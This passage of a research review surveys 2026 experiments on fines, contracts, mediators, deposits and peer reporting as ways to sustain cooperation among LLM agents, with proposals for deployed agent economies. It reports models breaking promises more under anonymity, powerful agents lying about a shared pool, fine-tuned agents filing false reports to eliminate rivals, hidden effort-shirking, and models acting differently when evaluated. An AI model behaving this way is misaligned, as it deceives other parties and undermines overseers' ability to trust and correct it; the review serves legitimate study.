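Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, put a single manager in charge of penalties. They tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3, Grok 3 and Qwen Plus, and told every agent to maximize its own earnings. Groups of five played 20 rounds with 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6. The manager could spend up to 10 tokens a round on punishment and up to 10 more on rewards. Each token spent took three from an agent or gave it three.

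In this game, a worker gains 13.6 tokens by withholding. The manager can cancel that gain by spending about 4.5 tokens, and gets 6.4 more from the pot if the worker then contributes everything. Even a selfish manager therefore has a reason to punish a lone free rider. But the whole punishment budget can remove only 30 tokens. Split evenly among four free riders, that is 7.5 each, which would deter none of them.

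Grok 3 contributed in 16 percent of its decisions without a manager and in 100 percent with one. This comparison exaggerates the manager's effect, because the groups with managers could also send messages and the groups without them could not. In a separate experiment with no manager, allowing messages raised Grok 3's contribution rate from 4.5 to 95 percent. Qwen Plus reached 62 percent with messages alone, and between 56 and 76 percent with messages and a manager.

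Mixed groups give a cleaner comparison because agents could talk whether or not they had a manager. Each group contained five of the six models. With an elected manager, agents contributed in 99 to 100 percent of decisions in every mix. Without one, contribution rates stayed high only in the mix that excluded Qwen, and fell by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in the others. In groups with both Qwen and Grok, both moved towards contributing nothing by the last round. Penalties seem to have mattered most where more than one agent was inclined to free ride.

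These percentages count any contribution above zero, so the same percentage can correspond to very different amounts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 workers always contributed, but gave only 10 tokens under a Qwen manager and almost 20 under a Claude or Grok manager.

Elections did little to discipline managers. Agents voted every five rounds, but groups of a single model kept their manager in all 27 elections, and mixed groups replaced theirs in only 4 of 48. Groups cooperated more under fixed managers than under elected ones, whereas elections raised contributions among Ugandan farmers. Paying the manager five tokens a round encouraged private deals, such as votes in exchange for favours. Two of the six models offered them without the salary, and five did with it.

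Several models broke slightly more promises about their contributions when punishment was anonymous. Claude, GPT-4o and Grok broke none when the whole group could see each punishment, but broke 2.0, 2.4 and 4.3 percent, respectively, when even the target could not tell who had imposed it. Qwen broke about 21 percent in both settings. Differences of a few points may be noise, since each setting had only about five runs. Gemini, for example, contributed in 96 percent of decisions in one experiment without a manager or messages, and in 55.5 percent in another with the same conditions.

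#### Leaders who cannot fine anyone

In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) tested leaders who had no power to punish. Agents running on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Flash harvested a shared stock for up to six cycles, and the stock regrew after each one. Candidates proposed policies, the others voted, and the winner reported on the harvest and opened a discussion. Groups with elected leaders earned 55.4 percent more than leaderless groups, and their stock lasted more than twice as long.

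The researchers prompted leaders to have characters ranging from altruistic to competitive, while leaderless groups contained only neutral agents. Some of the gain may therefore come from adding agents instructed to care about others. Elections helped mainly by keeping bad leaders out. With GPT-4o agents instructed to be honest, groups earned an average of 221 under a permanent leader who cared about the group, 179 under elected leaders, and 101 under a permanent competitive leader.

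*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) gave one agent more power over the resource and gave the others no way to punish it. Borah tested eleven models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5, o3, o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2, Grok-4.1, Mistral-Large-3, Gemini-3.1-Flash, Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B. Four copies of a model drew on a pool of 120 dollars for up to 12 rounds. Whatever they left doubled each round, up to the original 120. The more powerful agent was either a "boss", which chose after seeing what the others had taken, or a "king", which could also take everything that remained.

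The share of games that lasted all 12 rounds fell by an average of 34.5 percent with a boss and 72.7 percent with a king. It fell by 87.3 percent when the king could also lie to the others about the size of the pool. GPT-5 groups survived every game with a boss and none with a king.

Self-interest alone does not explain these collapses. Each agent earned a third of what it took plus a quarter of what the group left. If the other three take 15 dollars each, a king who also takes 15 earns 20 and can do the same next round. A king who takes the remaining 75 earns 25 once, and the pool is gone. A patient selfish king would wait until the last round to take everything, which is roughly what the kings did in the longest-lasting GPT-4o and o3 games. The other kings acted against their own long-term interests. The models could often calculate sustainable extraction, though. GPT-4o-mini answered every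 test question about it correctly, but its groups collapsed within a round or two under a king.

### Contracts and mediators

Fines are one of several ways to make cooperation worthwhile for self-interested agents. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four others. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, and told each model to maximize its own points. The models played four games against each other, including a three-player public goods game. In that game, everyone earns 1.5 if all contribute and 1 if none do, while a lone free rider earns 2 and leaves the others with 1 each. A player therefore always earns 0.5 more by withholding.

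A mediator is a program with a public plan that acts for any player who delegates their decision to it. For example, it might contribute for everyone if all three players delegate, and withhold for those who delegated if anyone stays out. When the other two delegate, a player earns 1.5 by delegating and 1 by staying out and withholding. If someone else stays out, delegating and withholding earn the same, because the mediator withholds too. Delegating is therefore at least as good as withholding, whatever the others do.

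The contracts, like those proposed for reinforcement-learning agents, set binding payments that depend on what each player does. In this game, having to pay 0.3 to each of the other two players would outweigh the gain from withholding.

With fines, somebody must decide to punish after the offence and often pays to do so, which leads to second-order free riding. Under a contract, the payment goes automatically to the other players, so the group loses nothing. A mediator takes no tokens from anyone. But players can refuse to sign a contract or delegate to a mediator, whereas a fine can be imposed without their agreement. Contracts and mediators also need software or an institution that everyone trusts to carry them out.

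In each game the models proposed their own contracts or mediators and voted on them. The next table gives the average payoff across the four games, as a share of what the players would gain by moving from universal defection to full cooperation. For the last column, the researchers simulated a population that gradually switched to the models that earned more.

| Mechanism | All models equally common | After better-earning models spread |
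|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation (partner's own record) | 32% | not tested |
| Reputation (also the records of past partners) | 23% | not tested |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Without a mechanism, nearly all the models defected, whether or not they used reasoning. The exception, GPT-4o, still free rode about 80 percent of the time in the public goods game. This counts against the idea that reasoning itself makes models selfish. But it does not directly contradict the result of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, who did not tell their models to maximize their own points, as was done here.

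Tewolde and colleagues proved that repeated play, mediators, contracts and the fuller version of reputation can all support full cooperation in equilibrium, provided that further rounds are likely enough for the mechanisms that rely on them. The theory does not predict the large differences between these mechanisms. One likely reason for the differences is that, under a good contract, models have little need to guess what others will do. In the public goods game, 94 percent of the proposed contracts made contributing at least as good as withholding, whatever the others did. Under reputation, models have to interpret a record of past behaviour, and they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record.

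Contracts can still divide the gains unevenly. On the table's scale, the version of Gemini without reasoning scored 114 percent, meaning it gained more than it would have if everyone had cooperated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 56 percent. *CoopEval* did not include fines. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) adds sanctions and a judicial mechanism to the list, in a simulated marketplace with hostile agents.

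#### Contracts that the agents write themselves

Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, tested what happens when models have to negotiate the details. Two copies of a model moved across a board of red and blue squares, paying a chip of the matching colour for each step. Each player had chips of almost only one colour, so they often needed each other's. They could promise to pay for a partner's later moves, but nothing enforced these promises. The models broke 32 percent of their promises on average, ranging from 1 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 percent for Qwen3-30B. The other models were GPT-4.1, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-235B.

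When the agents could agree beforehand on a contract that software enforced, their joint score rose from 77 to 89 percent of the maximum. Enforcement relied on a harsh penalty in which a player without the chips to honour the contract scored zero for the whole game.

Contracts in ordinary language did worse than no contract when each player depended on the other. Another model read the negotiation and judged which moves the agreement covered. Both players reached the goal in 46 percent of games with these contracts, compared with 61 percent with no contract and 79 percent with an enforced code contract. Both kinds of contract covered only about 1.3 of the two squares each player needed help with, so the agents still had to trade. After an ordinary-language agreement, the agents proposed less than half as many trades, often explaining that the contract already covered them.

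When one player could reach the goal alone, code contracts raised the weaker player's score by 68 percent and did not significantly change the stronger player's. A self-interested stronger player would have little reason to sign. The stronger agents usually signed anyway, so their behaviour does not reliably predict what a more careful negotiator would accept.

### How AI advice affects human groups

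Language models can also affect a public goods game without playing it. In an experiment by Kube and colleagues (2026), people contributed less when told that others might consult AI. Conditional cooperation may explain this. If people expect AI advice to favour selfish play, they will expect others to give less and so give less themselves. On Fischbacher and Gächter's average contribution schedule, a player who expects the others to give 4 tokens fewer gives 1.7 fewer.

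Pessimism of this kind would not change the fine needed to deter a selfish player, but it would reduce the largest fine a supervisor could collect.

### What the games can show

GPT-4o's behavior varies widely across these experiments. It gave 13.7 of 20 tokens when the prompt stated no goal and the group could reward contributors. It gave about 10 when Seyedin and colleagues told it to maximize its earnings and no manager was present. In the single-round game in *CoopEval*, it usually gave nothing. The games also differed in length, group size and incentives, so the wording of the goal may explain only part of the gap. Measurements of a model's cooperativeness therefore mean little without the prompt and rules used to obtain them.

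Small changes in wording can also affect contributions. Teo described the same penalty with four different words, leaving the payoffs unchanged. The 14-billion-parameter model gave 5.9 tokens in the final round when the prompt called the penalties "points" and 10.7 when it called them "punishment". The effect was not consistent across model sizes, so no rule for choosing words follows from it. Other patterns are more robust. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues changed the game's parameters and retold it as a story, Llama-3.3-70B still mostly cooperated and o1-mini still mostly defected.

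Another problem is that the models' training data probably includes text about these games. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that their models did best in the Prisoner's Dilemma partly because it is so common in training data. A model trained on research about public goods games could contribute because it associates punishment with cooperation, without working out whether the fine is large enough to deter free-riding. Teo found a similar pattern when varying the length of the game. The largest model gave 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end, as theory predicts, but it hardly ever gave less when the prompt identified the final round.

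Changing the size of the fine would help show whether an agent is calculating or recalling. In the running example, a fine that is certain to be imposed should deter a self-interested agent if it is 13 but not if it is 11. An agent that simply associates punishment with cooperation would treat the two alike. Rewriting the game as an unfamiliar task with the same payoffs would make the test harder to pass from memory.

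Comparisons between mechanisms are more reliable than the cooperation rate of any one model, because the models and most of the prompt stay the same while the rules change. But in these games the experimenter states every payoff. An agent doing real work must notice for itself that it is using a shared resource, and may have to weigh its user's instructions against the interests of people not mentioned in the prompt.

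Some evidence links people's behavior in these games to their behavior in real life, such as the study of Brazilian shrimpers. None of the language-model experiments tests the same model in both the game and a real task. A comparable test could give agents a shared computing budget and check whether the models that withheld tokens in the game also use more than their share.

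## Designing penalties for deployed AI agents

In the language-model experiments, a fine lowers a score that the model is often prompted to maximize. An agent that books travel or writes code for a company has no score of its own. The money it spends belongs to the person or company that runs it, so anyone designing a penalty has to ask whose behaviour the loss will change.

The running model can respond to a penalty only if it has information about the penalty when it chooses and its training or instructions lead it to avoid the loss. The penalty affects the next version of the model only if the developer trains on records of the violations, which works much like the reward changes described earlier. The developer is often a different company from the owner and may have little reason to train on these records. The owner can respond fastest, by rewriting the agent's instructions, limiting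 its tools, switching to another model or withdrawing the agent.

| Penalty | Effect on the running model | Loss to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller budget | It can do less, and may plan around that | Unfinished work |
| Suspension | Its task stops | Income until the agent returns |
| Removal | Its task ends | Future income under that name |
| Forfeited deposit | None, unless its instructions mention the deposit | The deposit |
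| Charge to the owner | None, unless its instructions mention the charge | The charge |

Suspension and removal also protect the group directly, because an absent agent cannot free ride.

Designers cannot assume that a model will behave well. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) reports that language models negotiated contracts and then broke them when that was convenient. It concludes that agent economies will need institutional incentives, because without them owners may encourage their agents to defect for profit.

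### Whether sanctions can work on an agent

Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) argue in *Dissociative Identity* that reputation and sanctions cannot discipline language-model agents. In human communities, people observe what someone does, record it under that person's name, and offer or refuse business accordingly. For reputation to sustain good behaviour, the person must keep one name, behave fairly consistently, meet the same community again and remember what happened. Others must be able to observe the behaviour and learn from its consequences. Losing a good name must hurt, and a new name must be hard to get. Hu and colleagues trace all eight conditions to the human body, which persists, suffers and is hard to copy.

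An agent's name, by contrast, reveals little about what is acting under it. An agent combines a model, instructions, tools, a memory store and the software that connects them, and its owner can replace any of these without changing its name or ratings. Its behaviour can also drift during long conversations, and some models behave differently during evaluation.

This is a strong objection to using past ratings to predict behaviour, but a weaker one to penalties. A penalty only has to fall on whoever decides what runs under the name, so an owner who swaps in a cheaper and less scrupulous model still pays the fine.

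Agents also lack a lasting memory of what happens to them. A model's weights stay fixed while it works, and it keeps notes between tasks in an external store that its owner can erase and attackers can corrupt. Hu and colleagues imagine telling an agent that it has been in jail. The agent may write contritely about the lesson, but it loses that lesson when its context resets. Models that kept learning after release might remember, but their behaviour would keep changing, making records of their past behaviour less useful.

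A penalty can still deter an agent that has no memory of past punishment. In the running example, a selfish player contributes after reading that the fine is 13, even if it has never paid one. An owner can put the rules and the agent's record in the agent's instructions before every decision. It is less certain whether models respond as a selfish player would. Teo's agents barely reacted to earlier rounds, whereas the models tested by Tewolde and colleagues cooperated far more once they could sign binding contracts.

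It is also unclear whether a loss matters to the agent itself. Social exclusion activates some of the same brain regions in people as physical pain does, and Hu and colleagues see nothing comparable in a language model. Deterrence theory only requires a party that chooses the option with the smaller loss, whether or not it suffers, and a model instructed to protect its budget may do that. But the owner writes those instructions and can leave them out, so the penalty has to reach the owner. Hu and colleagues accept this logic for companies, which also have no bodies. They argue that corporate reputation works because shareholders, executives and employees bear the consequences.

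They expect owner liability to weaken over time. Most agents today have an identifiable operator, but as agents hire other agents, the person at the start of the chain may take the blame for actions they barely understood or controlled. Eventually some agents may pay for their own computing and have no owner at all. Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib propose an "algorithmic corporation", a legal entity that humans own and AIs run, which could hold property and be sued. According to Hu and colleagues, this changes how liability is assigned without making the agent itself accountable. The distinction matters little for a public goods problem, because free riding is no longer worthwhile once whoever gains from it also bears the loss. Even an owner who cannot control a subcontracted agent can stop hiring it.

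Hu and colleagues would rather prevent violations than punish them. Their proposal ties an agent's name cryptographically to its exact configuration, resets its reputation whenever the configuration changes, monitors its actions as they happen and stops the agent when it deviates. Like the rule that eliminated violations in Alqithami's simulations by blocking every forbidden action, the proposal needs a precise definition of what is forbidden. It also doesn't settle how small a change should trigger a reset, which matters because an agent's memory changes with every task.

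The hardest point to answer from Hu and colleagues is that new identities cost almost nothing. An owner can delete a punished agent and start an identical one in seconds, so removal achieves little. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick proved that when new names are free, no equilibrium does better than one in which newcomers must accept worse treatment at first. Hu and colleagues concede that large enough deposits could make fake identities uneconomical, but they regard this as replacing reputation with economic regulation.

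### Deposits and registration

Suppose an agent joins the running example for one round, keeps its 20 tokens, collects its share of the pot and leaves. It can return under a new name, so the threat of exclusion from later rounds has no force. The supervisor can take only what the agent handed over on entry. If the agent loses a deposit $D$ whenever the supervisor detects it withholding, the deterrence condition applies with the deposit in place of the fine:

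$$qD \ge 12, \quad\text{or}\quad D \ge \frac{12}{q}$$

A deposit also works when free riders couldn't otherwise pay the fine. If the supervisor catches only a quarter of free riders, it needs a fine of 48 tokens, which it already holds as the deposit. Contributors get their deposits back, so they lose only what they could have earned with the money. At a return of 1 percent a round, a deposit of 48 tokens costs about half a token a round, compared with a gain of 12 from full cooperation. An owner who wants a hundred identities also has to make a hundred deposits.

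Slow checks require a larger deposit. If the supervisor catches every violation but only after five rounds, an agent can withhold its contribution five times, gain 60 tokens and leave. The deposit must then be at least 60 tokens and stay locked until the checks are complete. An owner with only 20 tokens could not join without borrowing or buying insurance, and insurance weakens the incentive to contribute unless the premium rises after a violation.

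A fixed deposit also loses its force as an agent's business grows. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model an agent that earns a fee on the business customers entrust to it and can at any time steal part of that business and start again under a new name. A better reputation brings more future fees, but it also brings more to steal. Let $s$ be the share of the business the agent can steal, $\phi$ its fee as a share of the business, and $\delta$ the discount factor. When reputations change slowly and there is no deposit, a better reputation makes stealing more tempting if

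$$s > \frac{\phi}{1-\delta}$$

The right-hand side is the present value of the fees on one unit of business. Gatta and colleagues use a fee of 6 percent and a theft of 70 percent in their simulations. With these values, the right-hand side is 0.6 at a discount factor of 0.9, which is below 0.7, so temptation grows with reputation. At a discount factor of 0.95 it is 1.2, so temptation shrinks with reputation. If locking up a deposit costs 2 percent of its value per period, their formula implies that a deposit above 12.5 percent of the business would make temptation shrink with reputation at a discount factor of 0.9 too. Gatta and colleagues warn that a very large deposit could use up the fee and make honest work unprofitable.

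Existing registries offer little of this protection. ERC-8004 is a standard for recording agents' identities and customer feedback on blockchains such as Ethereum. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined its records up to May 2026, when owners had registered more than 170,000 agents on three blockchains. Only 3 to 15 percent of the agents, depending on the blockchain, had a valid registration file and a working service. The researchers flagged 59 to 91 percent of reviewers as coordinated fake identities, and found that fabricating or destroying a reputation typically cost less than six cents. *AgentValve* (2026) adds that a reputation score does not limit how much a buyer can lose by trusting it. These findings support Hu and colleagues on reputation but are not evidence against deposits, because the part of the standard that allows independent checks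 backed by deposits had not gone live.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes combining deposits with owner liability. An agent could enter a market only if its identifier were tied to its owner's verified legal identity, and the same rule would apply to any agents it created. Before a high-stakes task, the agent would place a bond in escrow, an account that neither side controls. If an independent AI overseer found malice or negligence, the bond would go to the injured party or an insurance pool. The paper also suggests a charge that works like a fine for each token a player withholds in a public goods game. Agents that fill a shared database with redundant material make searches slower and less accurate for everyone, so each would pay a fee that rises with the redundancy of what it adds.

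In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues suggest that regulators could revoke the credentials of agents that break the rules, and might outlaw dealings with unregistered agents. Some benefits would require proof that each account belongs to a different person, so that nobody could claim more than one share. These rules would address the problem of easily replaced identities, but they need an authority to issue and check credentials. An overseer that decides who forfeits a bond could also make mistakes or take bribes, as the model supervisors described earlier did. Neither paper tests its proposals.

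### Agents that report one another

Someone also has to detect violations, and a platform with thousands of agents may be unable to inspect them all. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) tested what happens when agents can report each other, using three simulations of 15 rounds each. In the first, 16 to 64 agents marketed products on social media and competed for votes from simulated users. In the second, the same numbers of chatbot services competed in pairs to answer requests, and users voted for the better answer. In the third, 4 to 20 agents fished a shared lake whose stock could collapse. The agents' rules were adapted from Meta's advertising standards, OpenAI's usage policies and a United Nations fisheries code.

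Half the agents in each simulation were likely to break the rules. The researchers produced some of these by fine-tuning (further training) a model on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the simulations. They produced others with prompts, ranging from an instruction to win at all costs to an explicit instruction to misuse the reporting system. A removed agent earned nothing for the rest of the game.

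At first, the system removed any agent that was reported. Fine-tuned agents in the marketing and chatbot games filed many false reports against competitors without being trained to. The system therefore removed rule-abiding agents almost as fast as violators, and with the false positive rate so close to the detection probability, no penalty could deter violations.

The fishing game shows that whether agents report honestly depends on payoffs. When agents compete for votes, removing any rival helps. In the fishing game, an agent that fishes responsibly leaves more for the others, and the fine-tuned agents mostly reported real violations. Similarly, in the running example, an accuser who has a contributor removed loses 8 tokens a round if the MPCR stays at 0.4. But fishing agents instructed to win at all costs ignored the incentive to keep responsible agents, and their false reports removed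 most agents within three rounds.

Ye and Steinhardt then tried having a small language model check each report before anyone was removed. This helped, but false accusers could keep trying without penalty. Removing any agent whose report failed the check deterred them, but it also removed honest agents who had made a mistake.

Their remedy was to give each agent a reliability score based on its past reports. With $v$ reports that the checker upheld and $w$ that it rejected, the score is

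$$\rho=\frac{2+v}{3+v+w}$$

A new agent starts at 2/3. Each report adds the reporter's score to a total against the accused, and the checker examines the accused once the total reaches 2/3. A newcomer can therefore trigger a check alone, while agents with poor records need others to agree with them. An agent can still protect its score by mixing true reports with false ones, so the improved version makes each successive false report count for more:

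$$\rho=\frac{2+v}{3+v+k\,\frac{w(w+1)}{2}}$$

For an agent with ten true and ten false reports and $k = 3$, the first formula gives 0.52 and the second 0.07, so ten such agents would have to accuse the same target before the checker looked. If every false report counted three times, the agent's score would be 0.28 and would never fall below 0.25, however long it kept up the same mix of true and false reports.

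The table compares how well the rules separated violators from rule-abiding agents. A score of 1 means that a rule removed both at the same rate, and higher scores mean better separation.

| Rule | Marketing, fine-tuned | Chatbots, fine-tuned | Fishing, fine-tuned | Marketing, told to misuse reports | Chatbots, told to misuse reports | Fishing, told to misuse reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
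| Remove anyone reported | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Check every report | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 1.34 | 1.36 | 0.92 |
| Also remove false reporters | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 3.00 | 6.83 | 2.45 |
| Reliability score | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.63 | 1.62 | 1.56 |
| Score with escalating penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.94 | 1.83 | 2.23 |

Removing false reporters worked best against agents told to misuse the system, but it did worse than chance among fine-tuned chatbots. The escalating score came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings. Ye and Steinhardt report that their best rule removed half as many rule-abiding agents as the original one while catching the same share of violators. It also needed less checking than examining every report in 8 of the 12 settings.

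These figures measure how well each rule sorts agents, not whether the threat of removal made any agent behave better. Removed agents could not come back under new names. If they could, the agent with a score of 0.07 would return to 0.67 by registering again. A lower starting score would remove that advantage, but it would also silence honest newcomers. A reliability score therefore needs to be tied to a deposit or a verified owner.

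Hu and colleagues make a similar criticism of an earlier experiment in which language-model agents could cut ties with defectors. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* reports that cooperation in public goods games rose from 19 to 85 percent in that experiment, but the agents had fixed identities and configurations and faced no attackers.

### Incentives and prosocial agents

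All these penalties require someone to define free riding and recognize it. Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* that this limits what incentives can achieve. The rules do not distinguish between some future situations that call for different actions, so a single rule covers them all and will be wrong in some. Huang and colleagues prove that selfish agents then fall short of the best possible total payoff on average, whatever fines or bonuses the designer chooses.

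The proof depends mainly on the assumption that under every available mechanism there is some chance of a situation in which the best outcome is not an equilibrium. The loss follows almost immediately. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption fails if the rules can cover everything relevant, or if unlimited payments can depend on the right outcome. The theorem does not apply to the running example, because full contribution is always best and a supervisor can fine any shortfall. It may well apply to a shared software project, because a contract can require each agent to deliver code but may be unable to distinguish careful work from careless work.

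Huang and colleagues propose a prosocial agent, which adds $\lambda$ times the group's total payoff to its own. In the running example, contributing a token lowers an agent's own payoff by 0.6 and raises the group's total by 0.6, so an agent with $\lambda$ above 1 contributes without any fine. At $\lambda=0.5$, half the gain from withholding remains, so an expected fine of 6 instead of 12 is enough if the money stays in the group.

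They tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.1 Fast, in a Prisoner's Dilemma where each player also chose how much effort to make. Contracts could cover the decision to cooperate but not the effort. The table shows the average total payoff as a share of the maximum:

| | Told to maximize own payoff | No instruction | Told to maximize the group's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 0% | 9% | 99.5% |
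| Contract enforced by software | 39% | 87% | 99.9% |

Under the enforced contracts, agents told to be selfish cooperated about 82 percent of the time but cut back on effort that nobody could see. In a version without hidden effort, selfish and prosocial agents under contract differed by only 16 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The last column is unsurprising, since those agents were told to maximize what the table measures. The middle column is more relevant to deployed agents, and contracts made a large difference there.

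Most of the models were not prosocial by default. Huang and colleagues estimated $\lambda$ from the models' choices and got values close to zero for four of the five. The exception was GPT-4o, at 4.1 or more. But GPT-4o mostly free rode in Tewolde and colleagues' experiment when told to maximize its own points, so an owner can apparently override this disposition with a one-sentence instruction.

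Tewolde and colleagues object to relying on prosocial models because this works only if developers and users choose to deploy them. An owner who replaces a prosocial agent with a selfish one gains while the other owners lose, so choosing a prosocial agent contributes to a public good. Huang and colleagues found that a single selfish agent can make cooperation collapse. They suggest that agents inspect each other's code for prosocial instructions before working together, which would again require proof of which configuration is running.

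Fines on owners can close part of this gap, but only for detectable violations. For the rest, *Distributional AGI Safety* suggests safety certificates that let safer agents charge higher prices. These would give owners a reason to choose careful agents, as long as they could not earn a certificate with one model and then run another.
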